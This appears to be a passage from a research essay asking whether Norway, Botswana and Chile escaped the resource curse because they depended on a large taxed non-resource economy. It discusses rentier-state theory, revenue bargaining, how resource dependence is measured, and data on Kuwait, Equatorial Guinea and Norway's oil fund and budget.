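# Did countries that escaped the resource curse depend on a large taxed non-resource economy?

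## The argument that taxation keeps governments accountable

Many countries that export oil, gas or minerals have worse governments than their wealth would suggest, a pattern called the resource curse. Norway, Botswana and Chile are usually cited as exceptions. All three earned large sums from oil, diamonds or copper and kept accountable government or, in Chile's case, regained it. Accountable government here means that citizens, legislatures and courts can question, constrain and remove the people who govern, including through elections. One explanation for the exceptions is the taxed-economy thesis. According to this thesis, most income in these countries still came from people who worked outside the oil fields and mines, the state taxed that work, and a government that needs taxes has to stay on good terms with the people who pay them. The question is whether the three countries depended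 on such an economy to escape the curse.

### Rents and rentier states

A resource rent is the value of a resource's output minus the full cost of producing it, including a normal return on capital. If a barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $30 to find, pump and ship, including a normal profit, the rent is $50. Resource revenue is the part of the income from the resource that reaches the state through royalties, taxes, dividends or direct ownership. A government that collects $35 on each barrel can spend that money without having to persuade households to pay taxes.

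H. Mahdavy introduced the term "rentier state" in 1970 for states that depend mainly on rents from abroad. *The State in Oil Rentier Economies* (Abdulla, 1999) describes this income as owing very little to the society's productive work. Every economy has some rents, but *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) defines a rentier economy as one where they predominate, come from abroad and go mainly to the government. In such an economy, only a few people produce the rents, while everyone else distributes or uses them. The foreign origin matters because rent paid between residents, such as a farmer's rent to a landlord, requires someone in the country to produce the income first, whereas oil money from abroad does not. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition closely. Oil brought in more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports,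 but no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force worked in producing and distributing it. *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (Malik) argues that writers on the Middle East have overstated oil's role and should count aid and remittances as rents too.

Luciani called such states "allocative", as opposed to "productive". Beblawi wrote that their governments bought land from notable families at prices that had little to do with the market and gave a public job to most citizens who wanted one. He described budgets that listed payments but virtually no tax revenue. He concluded that citizens who pay virtually no tax ask for much less say in politics.

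That conclusion is one half of the political resource curse, the hypothesis that relying on resource revenue makes governments less democratic or less accountable. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, separate two mechanisms. A government that needs little tax has little reason to bargain with taxpayers, and it also has money for patronage and repression. A large taxed economy could restore the reason to bargain, but it would do less to prevent patronage and repression, because a ruler who collects 30 in taxes and 30 in rents can still spend the rents on both. Moore (2004), in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, lists other harms that taxes would not obviously cure, including foreign intervention to secure oil supplies and coups by rivals who want the rents.

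### How revenue bargaining works

In revenue bargaining, rulers concede influence or services in exchange for taxes that people could withhold. Theorists base the model mostly on western Europe, especially England. Moore (2007) reports in *How Does Taxation Affect the Quality of Governance?* that the English Parliament authorised a quarter of the Crown's revenue between 1560 and 1640, and 97 per cent between 1689 and 1714.

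The argument begins with a ruler who needs money, in early modern Europe usually for war. The ruler could take it by force, but on Moore's account coercion tends to bring in little, and unreliably, because people resist and the collectors are well placed to keep much of the proceeds. Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) also starts from rulers who try to take as much as they can. According to the summary of her theory in *A predatory democracy?*, they are limited by their relative bargaining power and their transaction costs, meaning the expense of negotiating, assessing and enforcing a tax.

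Taxpayers gain bargaining power when they can hide their income, move it or refuse to hand it over. Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that a government facing such taxpayers may do best to defer to their policy preferences in return for a greater willingness to pay, and that citizens get better terms the more mobile their assets are. Moore gives the example of a London merchant who exported Flemish cloth and imported Asian spices. If the king of England treated the merchant badly, the merchant could take the business to Amsterdam or Antwerp, where it would be welcome. Peasants could not move their land, so landlords and tax farmers could squeeze them.

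Both sides can gain from a deal, because predictable taxes let taxpayers invest with more confidence and let the ruler plan. Moore adds that regular bargaining needs a forum, so it strengthens an existing legislature or gives the ruler a reason to create one. Taxpayers also start to watch how the ruler spends the money.

A promise of influence is worth little, though, if the ruler can take it back once the money is in. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Government Responsiveness*, uses a small game to work out when a ruler has reason to accept a binding limit. A citizen earns an income Y and pays tax at a low rate, τL. The government's needs grow, and it considers a higher rate, τH. The citizen could put the asset to its next-best use, which would yield E a year after tax. The threat to leave is credible only if

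E > (1 − τH)Y,

that is, if leaving pays better than staying at the higher rate. The government heeds the threat only if it cares enough about the future. Its discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of next year's revenue, must be at least 1 − τL/τH.

Suppose a citizen earns 100 and the government can tax it at 20 or 40 per cent. A citizen who could get 70 elsewhere will leave if the rate rises to 40, because they would keep only 60 by staying. The government would then collect 40 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 20 every year, so it keeps the rate at 20 if it values next year's revenue at least half as much as this year's. If the citizen could get only 50 elsewhere, they will stay, so the government raises the tax. Citizens who can leave will not trust a mere promise of low taxes, so a ruler who wants extra money from them has to create formal institutions that give them some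 power to punish a broken promise.

Depending on taxpayers therefore makes a government accountable only if they can refuse to pay. Owners of oil wells would find it hard to refuse, because the wells cannot move, the owners have already invested large sums in them, and the state can easily see what they produce. Wiens points out that a dictator could hand the wells to private owners and tax away much of the profit, with little fear that the owners would leave. The state would then appear to depend on taxes, so a useful measure of tax reliance counts only taxes from outside the resource sector.

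The same logic applies less easily to wage earners, because it gives most influence to merchants and investors. Bates and Lien accept this when they describe how particular parts of the private sector gain control over policy. An employee whose tax is withheld from wages can emigrate, strike or work off the books, but cannot move the job abroad. If labour taxes help to produce accountability, they may do so more by irritating taxpayers than by leading them to threaten to leave. In *The Political Economy of Natural Resources*, Collier (2010) describes a model, built with Anke Hoeffler, in which citizens scrutinise the government only as far as taxes on their own incomes provoke them to. A corrupt politician needs tax revenue to steal from, but higher taxes bring more scrutiny. Once resource rents arrive, the politician prefers lower taxes, because the scrutiny that taxes provoke would protect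 the rents as well.

Scholars also dispute the European history. Levi argued that English monarchs made concessions because they had a weaker bargaining position than French monarchs. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, objects that representation emerged where the state was already strong, and that it began as a legal obligation. If Boucoyannis is right, a parliament that votes taxes may be more a sign that the state is capable than that it needs revenue. Moore, who is sympathetic to the bargaining argument, concedes that England had unusual advantages. It already had a parliament that was relatively open to large merchants, and those merchants were paying for a navy, which a king could not easily use against his own population.

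Governments today have more ways to avoid giving taxpayers influence in return for revenue. A seventeenth-century state spent most of its money on war, but states now also pay pensions and public salaries, so the same person may be a taxpayer, a pensioner and a public employee, with no settled view on whether taxes are too high. Large companies can negotiate their own terms in private. Moore (2023) describes how governments use spending and tax exemptions to protect themselves from the potential influence of organised taxpayers.

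### A budget of 100

Suppose a state spends 100 a year, rents cover whatever taxes do not, and taxpayers can withhold half of what they owe.

| Taxes supply | Rents supply | Taxpayers can withhold | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | 95 | 2.5 | 97.5 |

If taxes fund the whole budget, a revolt that halves tax revenue also halves the budget, and the ruler has to stop paying for things that keep the state running. If taxes fund 50 per cent of the budget, the same revolt removes a quarter of it, which hurts, but a determined ruler might get through it by putting off investment. If taxes fund 5 per cent and rents fund the rest, a rise of less than 3 per cent in rents would make up the loss, and the ruler could ignore the revolt.

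These are average shares, but a ruler who is short of money bargains over the additional revenue needed. Two states, for example, might each need another 10. In one, taxes already supply 50, but the oil company can provide the extra 10 by pumping from spare wells. In the other, taxes supply only 5, the wells are at capacity, and the government has neither savings nor credit. The first ruler need not concede anything new, while the second has to triple the tax take, from 5 to 15, and needs the cooperation of people who have never paid much. A fall in the oil price can have the same effect. If rents drop from 95 to 75 and spending stays the same, taxes have to rise from 5 to 25. Wiens's game models this situation, since it begins when the government's needs outgrow its existing revenue.

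Some evidence suggests that governments respond to how much of any additional revenue they can keep. Jin, Qian and Weingast (2004), in *Regional Decentralization and Fiscal Incentives*, found that non-state firms grew faster and state firms underwent more reform in Chinese provinces whose contracts let them keep a larger share of additional revenue. This finding concerns officials' interest in growth, so it applies to accountability only by analogy. Weingast, in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, shows that transfers between levels of government can even out resources between regions and still leave each region a strong incentive to raise its own revenue, which is a reason not to infer incentives from average revenue shares.

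The average still matters because it determines how much a refusal to pay can damage what the state already provides. A ruler who is 10 short can also cut spending or borrow from international lenders, who, as Moore notes, rarely have representatives in the national legislature. In Collier's model, a ruler with 95 in rents to protect might well forgo the 10 rather than provoke taxpayers into examining the accounts.

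### Three versions of the thesis

"A large taxed economy" can mean three different things, and a country can have one of them without the others.

The income version holds that governments stay accountable when most national income comes from outside the resource. People then do not rely on the ruler for their livelihoods, and more of them have skills or businesses they could take elsewhere. Evidence against this version would be a country where the resource produced most national income for decades while elections and courts continued to constrain the government.

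On the revenue version, most of the state's money has to come from taxes outside the resource sector. A country can earn most of its income outside that sector and still fail this test. If the resource produces 20 of a national income of 100, and the state captures 16 of that 20 but collects only a tenth of the other 80, the resource supplies two-thirds of revenue but only a fifth of income. A state that lived mainly on resource revenue through several elections, and whose rulers still left office when they lost, would be strong evidence against the revenue version. Accountability that held steady while tax reliance fell would also count against it.

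The labour-tax version is the narrowest because it requires most revenue to come from personal income tax on earnings, payroll taxes and social contributions. In the example just given, if half of the 8 in ordinary taxes came from sales taxes and customs duties, labour taxes would supply at most a sixth of the budget. An accountable resource exporter that raised its revenue largely from sales taxes, company taxes or duties would be evidence against this version but not against the revenue version.

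Countries with large taxed economies provide weaker evidence. If such a country has an unaccountable government, this shows that taxes are not sufficient for accountability, but the thesis does not require them to be. A country with high taxes and good government is only weak support alone, because the good government may have come first. Wiens explains the success of Norway and Canada by noting that both had consolidated democratic institutions before the large resource revenues arrived. Timing can help separate the explanations, especially where taxes fell or resource rents rose while the old institutions stayed in place.

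### Workers, soldiers, officials and voters

Even in a country where the government hardly relies on taxes, people could keep it accountable by refusing to work, fight, staff the state or vote for it.

Workers have leverage because they can stop output, whether or not they pay tax on their wages. A strike at an oil terminal can stop the state's revenue on the day it begins, although probably few people in an oil state could call one, given the figure of 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force. States once needed soldiers as much as money and conscripted them in large numbers. Few armies now depend heavily on conscripts, according to Moore, and a ruler with rents can buy equipment and hire professionals, including foreign mercenaries, who are less likely to lead a coup.

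Rulers need officials to run the ministries, but officials can depend on the ruler instead. Collier reports a model by Robinson, Torvik and Verdier in which public employees know that their jobs will last only as long as their patron stays in power, so a large payroll entrenches the ruler. Voters have power over incumbents only where they can choose freely and the count is honest, and Collier lists bribery, intimidation and ballot fraud among the ways incumbents escape that power.

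To influence a government, people must be able to withhold something it needs. Wiens observes that a government that depends on people for their votes will not change course because they can withhold money it does not need. Elections are therefore a serious alternative to the taxed-economy explanation in any country where they are real, since voters there might have constrained the government even if nobody had paid tax.

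Artificial intelligence has revived the question because it could weaken several of these dependences at once. If AI systems did most of the paid work, there would be less wage income to tax, and rulers might need fewer workers, officials and soldiers. A government could then get its revenue from a few AI producers, much as an oil exporter gets its revenue from oil.

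## How much of the economy and the budget comes from resources

A resource can account for a quarter of a country's GDP and three-quarters of its government's revenue. Writers on the resource curse cite both figures, which are easy to confuse, and each version of the taxed-economy thesis depends on a different one.

Resource rents as a share of GDP compare the surplus from extraction with everything a country produces in a year. The World Bank publishes the standard estimate. According to Our World in Data, the Bank subtracts the average cost of producing a unit of oil, gas, coal, metal or timber from its price, then multiplies the difference by the quantity extracted. *Total natural resources rents (% of GDP)*, a page from the French development institute FERDI, specifies that the costs include a normal return on capital, so this is rent in the sense defined earlier. IHSN's *Oil rents (%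 of GDP)*, which reproduces the Bank's notes, explains that rent in national accounts is instead a payment to the owner of land or of a deposit, which is closer to a royalty.

Extractive output as a share of GDP is larger than the rent share because it also includes the sector's wages and the ordinary return on its rigs and mines. Resource revenue as a share of state revenue measures how much of the government's money comes from resources, and the labour tax share measures how much comes from taxing people's work. These two shares need not add up to 100 per cent, since state revenue also includes sales taxes, customs duties and ordinary company taxes.

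### An invented gas exporter

Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and sells gas for 50. The gas company spends 10 on goods and services from other firms and 5 on wages, and earns 10 as a normal return on its capital. The remaining 25 is rent. The government collects 18 of the rent, and the foreign company keeps 7. Farms, shops and offices produce the other 60 of GDP, and the government collects 4 from them in sales taxes and duties and 2 in labour taxes. Its total revenue is 24.

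Rents are then 25 per cent of GDP and extractive output is 40 per cent, while resources provide 75 per cent of state revenue and labour taxes provide 8 per cent. Gas pays for most of the state even though most of the economy lies outside the gas sector. The country therefore passes the test for the income version of the thesis but fails the tests for the other two versions.

If the price of gas rises by half and nothing else changes, sales rise to 75, rents to 50 and GDP to 125, so rents are now 40 per cent of GDP. If the government still takes the same share of rents, resource revenue rises to 86 per cent of state revenue and the share from labour taxes falls to 5 per cent, even though nobody outside the gas field earns less or pays less tax.

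GDP also includes profits that leave the country. At the original price, the company might send its 7 of rent and 8 of its normal return to shareholders abroad. That 15 counts towards GDP because the production took place inside the country, but residents don't receive it, so their income is 85. Farms, shops and offices supply 71 per cent of that income, compared with 60 per cent of GDP. Where foreign companies own the wells, the resource's share of GDP can therefore overstate how much residents depend on it.

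### Rents in nine countries

The World Bank's estimates are the easiest to compare because they use one method everywhere, though as of July 2026 the series ended in 2021. The 2021 figures below come from Insider Monkey's *Top 20 Countries With Most Natural Resources in the World* and PaintMaps' *Oil rents (% of GDP) (World)*, which republish the Bank's numbers. The 2019 figures come from IndexMundi, which also republishes them, in its *Kuwait* and *Timor-Leste* pages and its rankings *Oil rents (% of GDP)* and *Natural gas rents (% of GDP)*.

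| Country | Rents, % of GDP | Peak, where the latest figure misleads | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 10 (2021) | | Predates the gas prices of 2022 |
| Botswana | No usable figure | | The series omits diamonds |
| Chile | 16.9 (2021) | | The series omits lithium |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 4.6 (2019) | | Gas only |
| Guyana | 22.1 (2021) | | Oil only, early in production |
| Saudi Arabia | 25.6 (2021) | | |
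| Kuwait | 42.7 (2019) | 73.5 (1974) | |
| Equatorial Guinea | 29.1 (2019) | Above 50 (between 1995 and 2018) | Oil and gas only |
| Timor-Leste | 45.3 (2019) | 82.0 (2015) | Erratic series |

Botswana has no usable figure because the World Bank's definition of mineral rents, as reproduced by IndexMundi, covers tin, gold, lead, zinc, iron, copper, nickel, silver, bauxite and phosphate, but not diamonds. Ranking countries by this series would make one of Africa's best-known resource exporters appear to have almost no resource rents.

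The difference between the two dates matters less for some countries than for others. Saudi Arabia's oil rents were 24.2 per cent of GDP in 2019 and 23.7 per cent in 2021, but Libya's rose from 43.9 to 56.4 per cent. Prices can change the figure a lot in a single year. Kuwait's rents fell from 50.9 per cent of GDP in 2014 to 37.1 per cent in 2015, after the oil price collapsed. They had been as low as 9.2 per cent in 1991, the year of the Gulf War. In July, the International Monetary Fund (2026) reported that war in the Middle East had reduced Saudi Arabia's oil deliveries in 2026, but that higher prices had more than made up for the lost volume. Oil can therefore become a larger part of an economy even while the country exports less of it.

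Equatorial Guinea is the clearest case where the latest figure is misleading. Its hydrocarbon production had fallen 56 per cent from its 2008 peak by the time the IMF (2024) agreed a reform programme with the government, and the Fund expected a further fall of 32 per cent by 2029. The economy shrank by an estimated 6.4 per cent in 2025 (IMF 2026). Judging how oil affected the country's politics requires looking at the boom years, when rents exceeded half of GDP, as well as the recent decline.

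### Where the state's money comes from

Budget shares are harder to compare. The broadest collection is the Government Revenue Dataset, hosted by UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute in Helsinki. The November 2025 edition covers 196 countries, according to ICTD's *Government Revenue Dataset* (2025). In its guide to the data, UNU-WIDER (2023) acknowledges that relatively few governments report a total for resource revenue. Some report the part they collect as tax, and others the non-tax part, such as dividends. UNU-WIDER suggests subtracting non-resource taxes from total revenue and treating the remainder as a rough measure of resource revenue. That remainder also includes fees, fines and possibly foreign grants, so it could mislead in a country that depends on aid. Where resource revenue is very small, generally below 1 per cent of GDP, the dataset usually has no separate figure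 and counts all tax as non-resource tax.

Much of the confusion comes from company tax. *Government Revenue Dataset* (Oppel, McNabb and Chachu, 2021) describes resource taxes as mostly corporate taxes on extraction, but a government that taxes oil companies under its general company tax may publish no separate figure for oil. Norway's rules show how large the resulting error could be. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, an official account of the industry, oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22 per cent, then a special tax of 71.8 per cent on a base that excludes the company tax. On a profit of 100, they pay 22 plus 56, or 78. Counting the 22 as ordinary company tax would leave more than a quarter of the tax on that profit out of resource revenue.

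Taxes on oil companies are only part of Norway's oil income. In October 2025 the government expected to receive a net 656 billion kroner from petroleum that year. It expected 373 billion of this to come from taxes on the companies, 239 billion from fields and pipelines in which the state owns shares directly, and 35 billion from dividends paid by Equinor, an energy company in which the state holds 67 per cent. The rest was expected to come from environmental taxes and fees.

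Labour taxes are the least reliable of the four measures. The dataset's category for taxes on individuals includes capital gains as well as earnings, and some governments do not separate personal from corporate income tax. Reporting of social contributions is so patchy that UNU-WIDER advises most users to leave them out. Leaving them out is sensible when comparing many countries, but it removes one of the three parts of labour taxes, probably a large one in some countries.

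Equatorial Guinea taxes very little. The IMF (2025) put its revenue in 2024 at 17.9 per cent of GDP. Hydrocarbons supplied 14.5 per cent of GDP, or 81 per cent of the total, and all other sources, including labour taxes, supplied the remaining 3.4 per cent of GDP. Tax revenue across the world was 17.5 per cent of GDP in the same year, according to the IMF's *World Revenue Longitudinal Database (WoRLD)* (2026).

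The Fund's report also appears to give the country's budget deficit before hydrocarbon revenue as a share of both GDP (11.7 per cent) and GDP outside hydrocarbons (17.0 per cent). The ratio of these figures implies that hydrocarbons produced about 31 per cent of GDP. The government was therefore collecting about 5 per cent of the value of everything else. The state hardly taxed its non-resource economy, which was sizeable at least recently, and it did not become accountable, since President Obiang has ruled since 1979. Supporters of the revenue version would expect that result. It does not refute the income version either, because in that version a large non-resource economy is not sufficient for accountability.

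### Income from an invested fund

The share of Kuwait's budget that comes from resources depends on whether investment income is counted. In the financial year that ended in March 2025, general government revenue was 36.7 billion dinars, according to the IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Oil brought in 19.4 billion, or 53 per cent. Another 12.9 billion was investment income, which the IMF attributes to the Kuwait Investment Authority, the state's savings fund. Taxes and fees supplied 0.6 billion and social contributions 0.1 billion. Even if all those taxes and fees had come out of wages, labour taxes would have been less than 2 per cent of revenue.

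Kuwait depends on oil for 53 per cent of its revenue, or 88 per cent if the fund's earnings are included. Those earnings are dividends and interest on foreign shares and bonds, which are not resource rent and which the World Bank does not count as such. If only oil counts as resource revenue, the IMF projects that the resource share will fall to 47 per cent in the following year and 44 per cent by 2031/32, while taxes and fees rise only from 0.6 to 1.0 billion dinars. Kuwait would then appear to be escaping dependence on oil, although it would mainly have replaced one source of non-tax income with another.

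The wider figure suits the bargaining argument better because dividends reduce a ruler's need for taxpayers as much as royalties do. The same issue arises in Norway, whose fund held about 19,800 billion kroner at the end of 2024. A 3 per cent return would be 594 billion kroner, almost as much as the petroleum cash flow expected for 2025, and would continue after petroleum production ended.

Fund income can also distort comparisons with GDP. In the IMF's summary table for Kuwait, the line labelled "Oil", equal to 68.4 per cent of GDP in 2024, includes the fund's estimated earnings, according to a footnote. Those earnings arise largely abroad, so they add to the government's revenue without adding to GDP, and the line does not measure oil's share of the economy. Comparing two versions of another budget measure in the same report, as with Equatorial Guinea, suggests that the oil sector produced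 about 39 per cent of Kuwait's GDP in 2025.

### Nearly all revenue, but not nearly all income

Some states have drawn nearly all their revenue from rents. Beblawi put rents at more than 90 per cent of budget revenue in the Arab oil states of the 1980s. Kuwait's share was still 94 per cent in 2022, counting earnings from its sovereign wealth fund, and the IMF says that hydrocarbons provide a larger share of revenue there than in any other Gulf monarchy.

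Measured against GDP, no country in these figures has come as close to living on rents alone. The best-documented high share is Kuwait's, which peaked at 73.5 per cent in 1974 and was still 68.9 per cent in 1980, before falling to 47.3 per cent in 1981. Timor-Leste's share was higher, at 82.0 per cent in 2015, but that figure is hard to trust. Kuwait's share dropped by more than a quarter that same year, and the Timor-Leste series has no totals for the previous eleven years. Timor-Leste's share then fell to 42.2 per cent in 2016, rose to 73.3 per cent in 2018 and fell back to 45.3 per cent in 2019. Almost all of the rise to 2018 and the fall in 2019 came from gas, whose share nearly doubled and then halved while oil's barely changed. An error in the data seems at least as likely as a real change of that size.

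Resource rents rarely get near 100 per cent of GDP, even in a country that produces little else, because spending them adds to the rest of GDP. Suppose a state receives 100 in rents and pays 50 of it to teachers, clerks and police. National accountants value public services at what they cost, so those salaries raise GDP to 150, and rents fall to 67 per cent of it. When the teachers spend their pay in local shops, the share falls again. The non-resource economy has grown, but it would shrink quickly if the rents stopped.

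Non-oil production was about 61 per cent of Kuwait's GDP in 2025, but the public wage bill exceeded 31 per cent of GDP in 2024/25, equal to roughly half of non-oil production. About 80 per cent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, at wages 40 to 60 per cent above those for comparable private jobs. The state that pays them relies on oil revenue and its savings from oil.

The income version of the thesis assumes that people outside the resource sector do not rely on the ruler for their livelihoods. A large non-resource share of GDP does not establish this. Testing it requires knowing how much people could still earn if the state stopped spending its resource rents at home, which none of the four measures captures.

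## Norway: a tax-funded democracy before oil

When Norway began producing oil in 1971, from the Ekofisk field in the North Sea, it was already a long-established democracy with a state funded mainly by taxes. Governments had needed the support of the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, since 1884. Nearly all men had been able to vote since 1898, and women on the same terms since 1913. Only the German occupation of 1940–45 had interrupted this system, and in 1965 voters ended a long run of Labour governments.

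### What Norwegians paid before oil

Norwegian taxes came to 29.6 per cent of GDP in 1965 and 34.4 per cent in 1970, according to the OECD's *Tax levels and tax structures, 1965-2003*. Among OECD countries with figures, the averages were 25.8 and 28.3 per cent, and Norway had the tenth-highest taxes in 1965 and the sixth-highest in 1970.

Norway's statistics agency, Statistisk sentralbyrå, gives higher figures, 34.9 and 41.2 per cent, in *Offentlig forvaltning. Påløpte bruttoskatter, overføringer til private og nettoskatter*. Different definitions explain part of the gap. Borgenvik (1965) warned in *Aktuelle skattetall 1965* that the OECD's national accounts defined both tax and national product somewhat differently from Norway's, so the two sets of figures were not fully comparable. Both series show that taxes were high and rising before any oil money arrived, but only the Norwegian series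 shows how the burden was divided between types of tax.

| Year | All taxes, % of GDP | Direct | Social contributions | Indirect | Petroleum taxes (included in the columns to the left) | All taxes except petroleum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 34.9 | 13.6 | 6.7 | 14.6 | none | 34.9 |
| 1970 | 41.2 | 13.3 | 9.7 | 18.2 | none | 41.2 |
| 1975 | 47.1 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 17.8 | 0.9 | 46.2 |
| 1980 | 50.7 | 21.5 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 8.2 | 42.5 |
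| 1985 | 49.8 | 20.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 10.1 | 39.7 |
| 1986 | 48.0 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.5 | 3.5 | 44.5 |
| 1988 | 48.5 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| 1990 | 46.9 | 17.9 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 4.3 | 42.6 |

Direct taxes and social contributions together made up 58 per cent of the total in 1965 and 56 per cent in 1970. Labour taxes made up a smaller share, because direct taxes also include taxes on companies and wealth. Norway before oil clearly fits the revenue version of the taxed-economy thesis, but perhaps not the labour-tax version, since labour taxes may have supplied less than half of revenue.

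Wage earners could hardly have overlooked what they paid. Borgenvik's list of their direct taxes in the mid-1960s includes municipal and state income tax, a tax-equalisation levy and a tax for development aid. They also paid premiums for old-age pensions, war pensions, sickness, disability, unemployment and support for widows and mothers. The statistics agency published the figures because its tax research office received a stream of enquiries every year related to the public debate about taxes.

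The government returned much of the money through subsidies and transfers to households and others, which equalled 39 per cent of taxes in 1965 and 42 per cent in 1970. Many taxpayers therefore also received benefits, which complicates the bargaining model.

### Petroleum taxes through the 1980s

Petroleum taxes raised little revenue for most of the 1970s. They were still below 1 per cent of GDP in 1975, but rose to 8.2 per cent in 1980 and 10.1 per cent in 1985, when they made up a fifth of all taxes. The government's total petroleum income was higher, because these figures exclude what the state earned as an owner of oil fields and companies.

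Norway's taxes from everything except petroleum fell from 46.2 to 39.7 per cent of GDP between 1975 and 1985, but this may be mostly because oil production had made GDP larger. If petroleum accounted for a sixth of GDP in 1985, for example, the other taxes would have been almost 48 per cent of the remaining economy. Collier's model predicts that a government will tax its citizens less as oil money comes in, but in this example there would have been no such easing.

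When the oil price collapsed in 1986, petroleum taxes fell from 10.1 to 3.5 per cent of GDP in a single year, but total taxes fell by only 1.8 percentage points. In the OECD's series, total taxes rose by 2.2 points, perhaps because the agencies record taxes at different times. A state that relied on oil for most of its revenue would have lost much of its budget, but Norway could still tax the rest of its economy.

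In the spring of 1986, Kåre Willoch's centre-right government proposed austerity measures that included a higher petrol tax. It lost a confidence vote in the Storting over them, and Labour took office. This is about as close as modern Norway comes to the bargaining model, because rents had fallen, the government needed more tax revenue, and the legislature could force it out. But the Storting had been able to bring down governments for a century by then, so an explanation based on old institutions fits the episode just as well.

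### Where the money comes from in 2026

In May 2026, the Ministry of Finance expected central government revenue of 2,445 billion kroner for the year (*The Revised National Budget*, 2026). Petroleum would supply 721 billion, or 29 per cent, and taxes from the mainland economy 1,566 billion, or 64 per cent. Other income would make up the remaining 158 billion. Norwegians also pay taxes to municipalities and counties, so the mainland's share of all public revenue is higher than 64 per cent.

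The 29 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much oil money the government is spending. In October 2025, when the ministry first proposed the 2026 budget, it expected 557 billion from petroleum, or 25 per cent of revenue. War in the Middle East then drove up energy prices, and by May the ministry expected 164 billion more. Its planned spending of oil money barely changed, from 579.4 to 579.0 billion, and almost all of the extra revenue went into savings.

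It could do so because the budget keeps petroleum income separate from everything else. The state deducts its own petroleum expenses, about 36 billion, from that income and pays the remaining 686 billion into the oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global. The rest of the 2026 budget has income of 1,724 billion and spending of 2,191 billion, and a transfer from the fund covers the deficit of 466 billion.

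The transfer measures how much oil money the state uses in a year, but it also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to oil. The Ministry of Finance prefers a "structural" figure, an estimate of what the transfer would be in a normal year. According to the ministry's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, most of the difference between the two in 2026 comes from a change in how wage tax reaches the state. The Storting abolished a scheme for holding withheld tax, so the last instalment for 2025 arrived in the same year as nearly all the tax for 2026. The ministry estimated this and related accounting effects at 94 billion kroner. The extra cash reduces the transfer only once.

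Two measures of Norway's dependence on oil money suggest opposite trends from 2025 to 2026. The transfer falls from 480 to 466 billion kroner, while structural spending rises from 511 to 579 billion.

| Measure of oil dependence, revised 2026 budget | Share |
|---|---|
| Petroleum revenue as a share of budget revenue | 29% |
| Petroleum revenue plus the fund's interest and dividends, as a share of revenue including them | 40% |
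| Transfer from the fund as a share of spending outside petroleum | 21% |
| Structural fund spending as a share of spending outside petroleum | 26% |

The 40 per cent figure is the one comparable with Kuwait's 88 per cent, because both include savings fund earnings. On that basis, mainland taxes supply 55 per cent of Norway's revenue, which is still more than half, but by a much smaller margin than 64 per cent.

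The structural share is the most useful of the four for judging who pays for the state, and it has been rising fast. The ministry put it at 21.5 per cent of budget expenditure in 2024, 25.8 per cent in 2025 and 26.8 per cent in its proposal for 2026. The same calculation with the 2025 accounts and the revised 2026 budget gives slightly lower shares of 24.6 and 26.4 per cent.

The government's budget for 2027, presented on 7 October 2026, proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner of fund money, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). This is an increase of only 4.9 billion after inflation, and it equals 2.7 per cent of the fund, the same share as in 2026. A budget agreement in November added 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026), which would bring the total to about 616 billion. The fund's share of the budget would then rise above the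 revised 2026 figure unless other spending grew by more than about 6 per cent in cash terms. The steep climb of 2024 to 2026 has therefore probably slowed, but nothing suggests that it has reversed.

### Could the mainland live without the oil money?

Norway's non-resource economy depends far less than Kuwait's on government spending of resource rents. The mainland produced about four-fifths of GDP in 2025, and structural fund spending equalled 11.6 per cent of mainland output. Ending that spending would have directly cut demand by at most about an eighth of the mainland economy, before any knock-on effects. In Kuwait, the public wage bill alone equals roughly half of non-oil production.

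Mainland businesses also exported goods and services worth 1,216 billion kroner in 2025, more than the 1,100 billion that the country earned from crude oil and natural gas. The mainland still depends partly on petroleum, because some of those exporters make equipment for oil companies, and oil and gas investment of 283 billion kroner in Norway gives other firms work. But most Norwegians outside the oil industry could probably still earn a living if the rents stopped, as the income version of the thesis requires.

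Norway taxes its mainland economy heavily. Mainland taxes to central government equalled about 32 per cent of mainland GDP in 2025, compared with about 5 per cent of the non-resource economy in Equatorial Guinea.

### Voters and the money they cannot spend

The oil fund has been a source of dissatisfaction among Norwegian voters. In *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, Listhaug (2005) argued that the state's large role in the oil industry had raised people's expectations of what they would get from it. Most of the wealth then went into a fund invested abroad, "a fast growing cake that voters cannot eat", and voters came to see the government as too reluctant to spend. Listhaug concluded that this dissatisfaction had most likely contributed to a decline in political trust, and described the result as a mild form of the resource curse.

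Voters who trust a government less can still hold it accountable. Those who resent how it handles the oil money are watching what it does, and they can vote for someone else. Listhaug's finding is some evidence against the idea that people scrutinise a government only when it taxes them, because these voters were complaining about money that was never taken from their pay. But they were also heavily taxed, and may have learned to scrutinise the government because of those taxes.

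Norwegians still follow both their tax money and their oil money. *Er det dette skattepengane mine går til?* (Vigsnæs, 2024), an interactive article for the public broadcaster NRK that was updated for the 2027 budget, gives readers a personal receipt for their taxes. A person who pays 78,654 kroner in income tax and social contributions to the state can see that 8,612 of it goes to hospitals and 6,593 to defence. Three days before the budget came out, *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart* (Vigsnæs, 2026) let the same readers look up the value of their own share of the oil fund, and reported that a growing part of the savings goes to the state budget. Citizens can evidently feel that they own the state's money even though they also pay taxes.

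### Has the fund made politicians careless?

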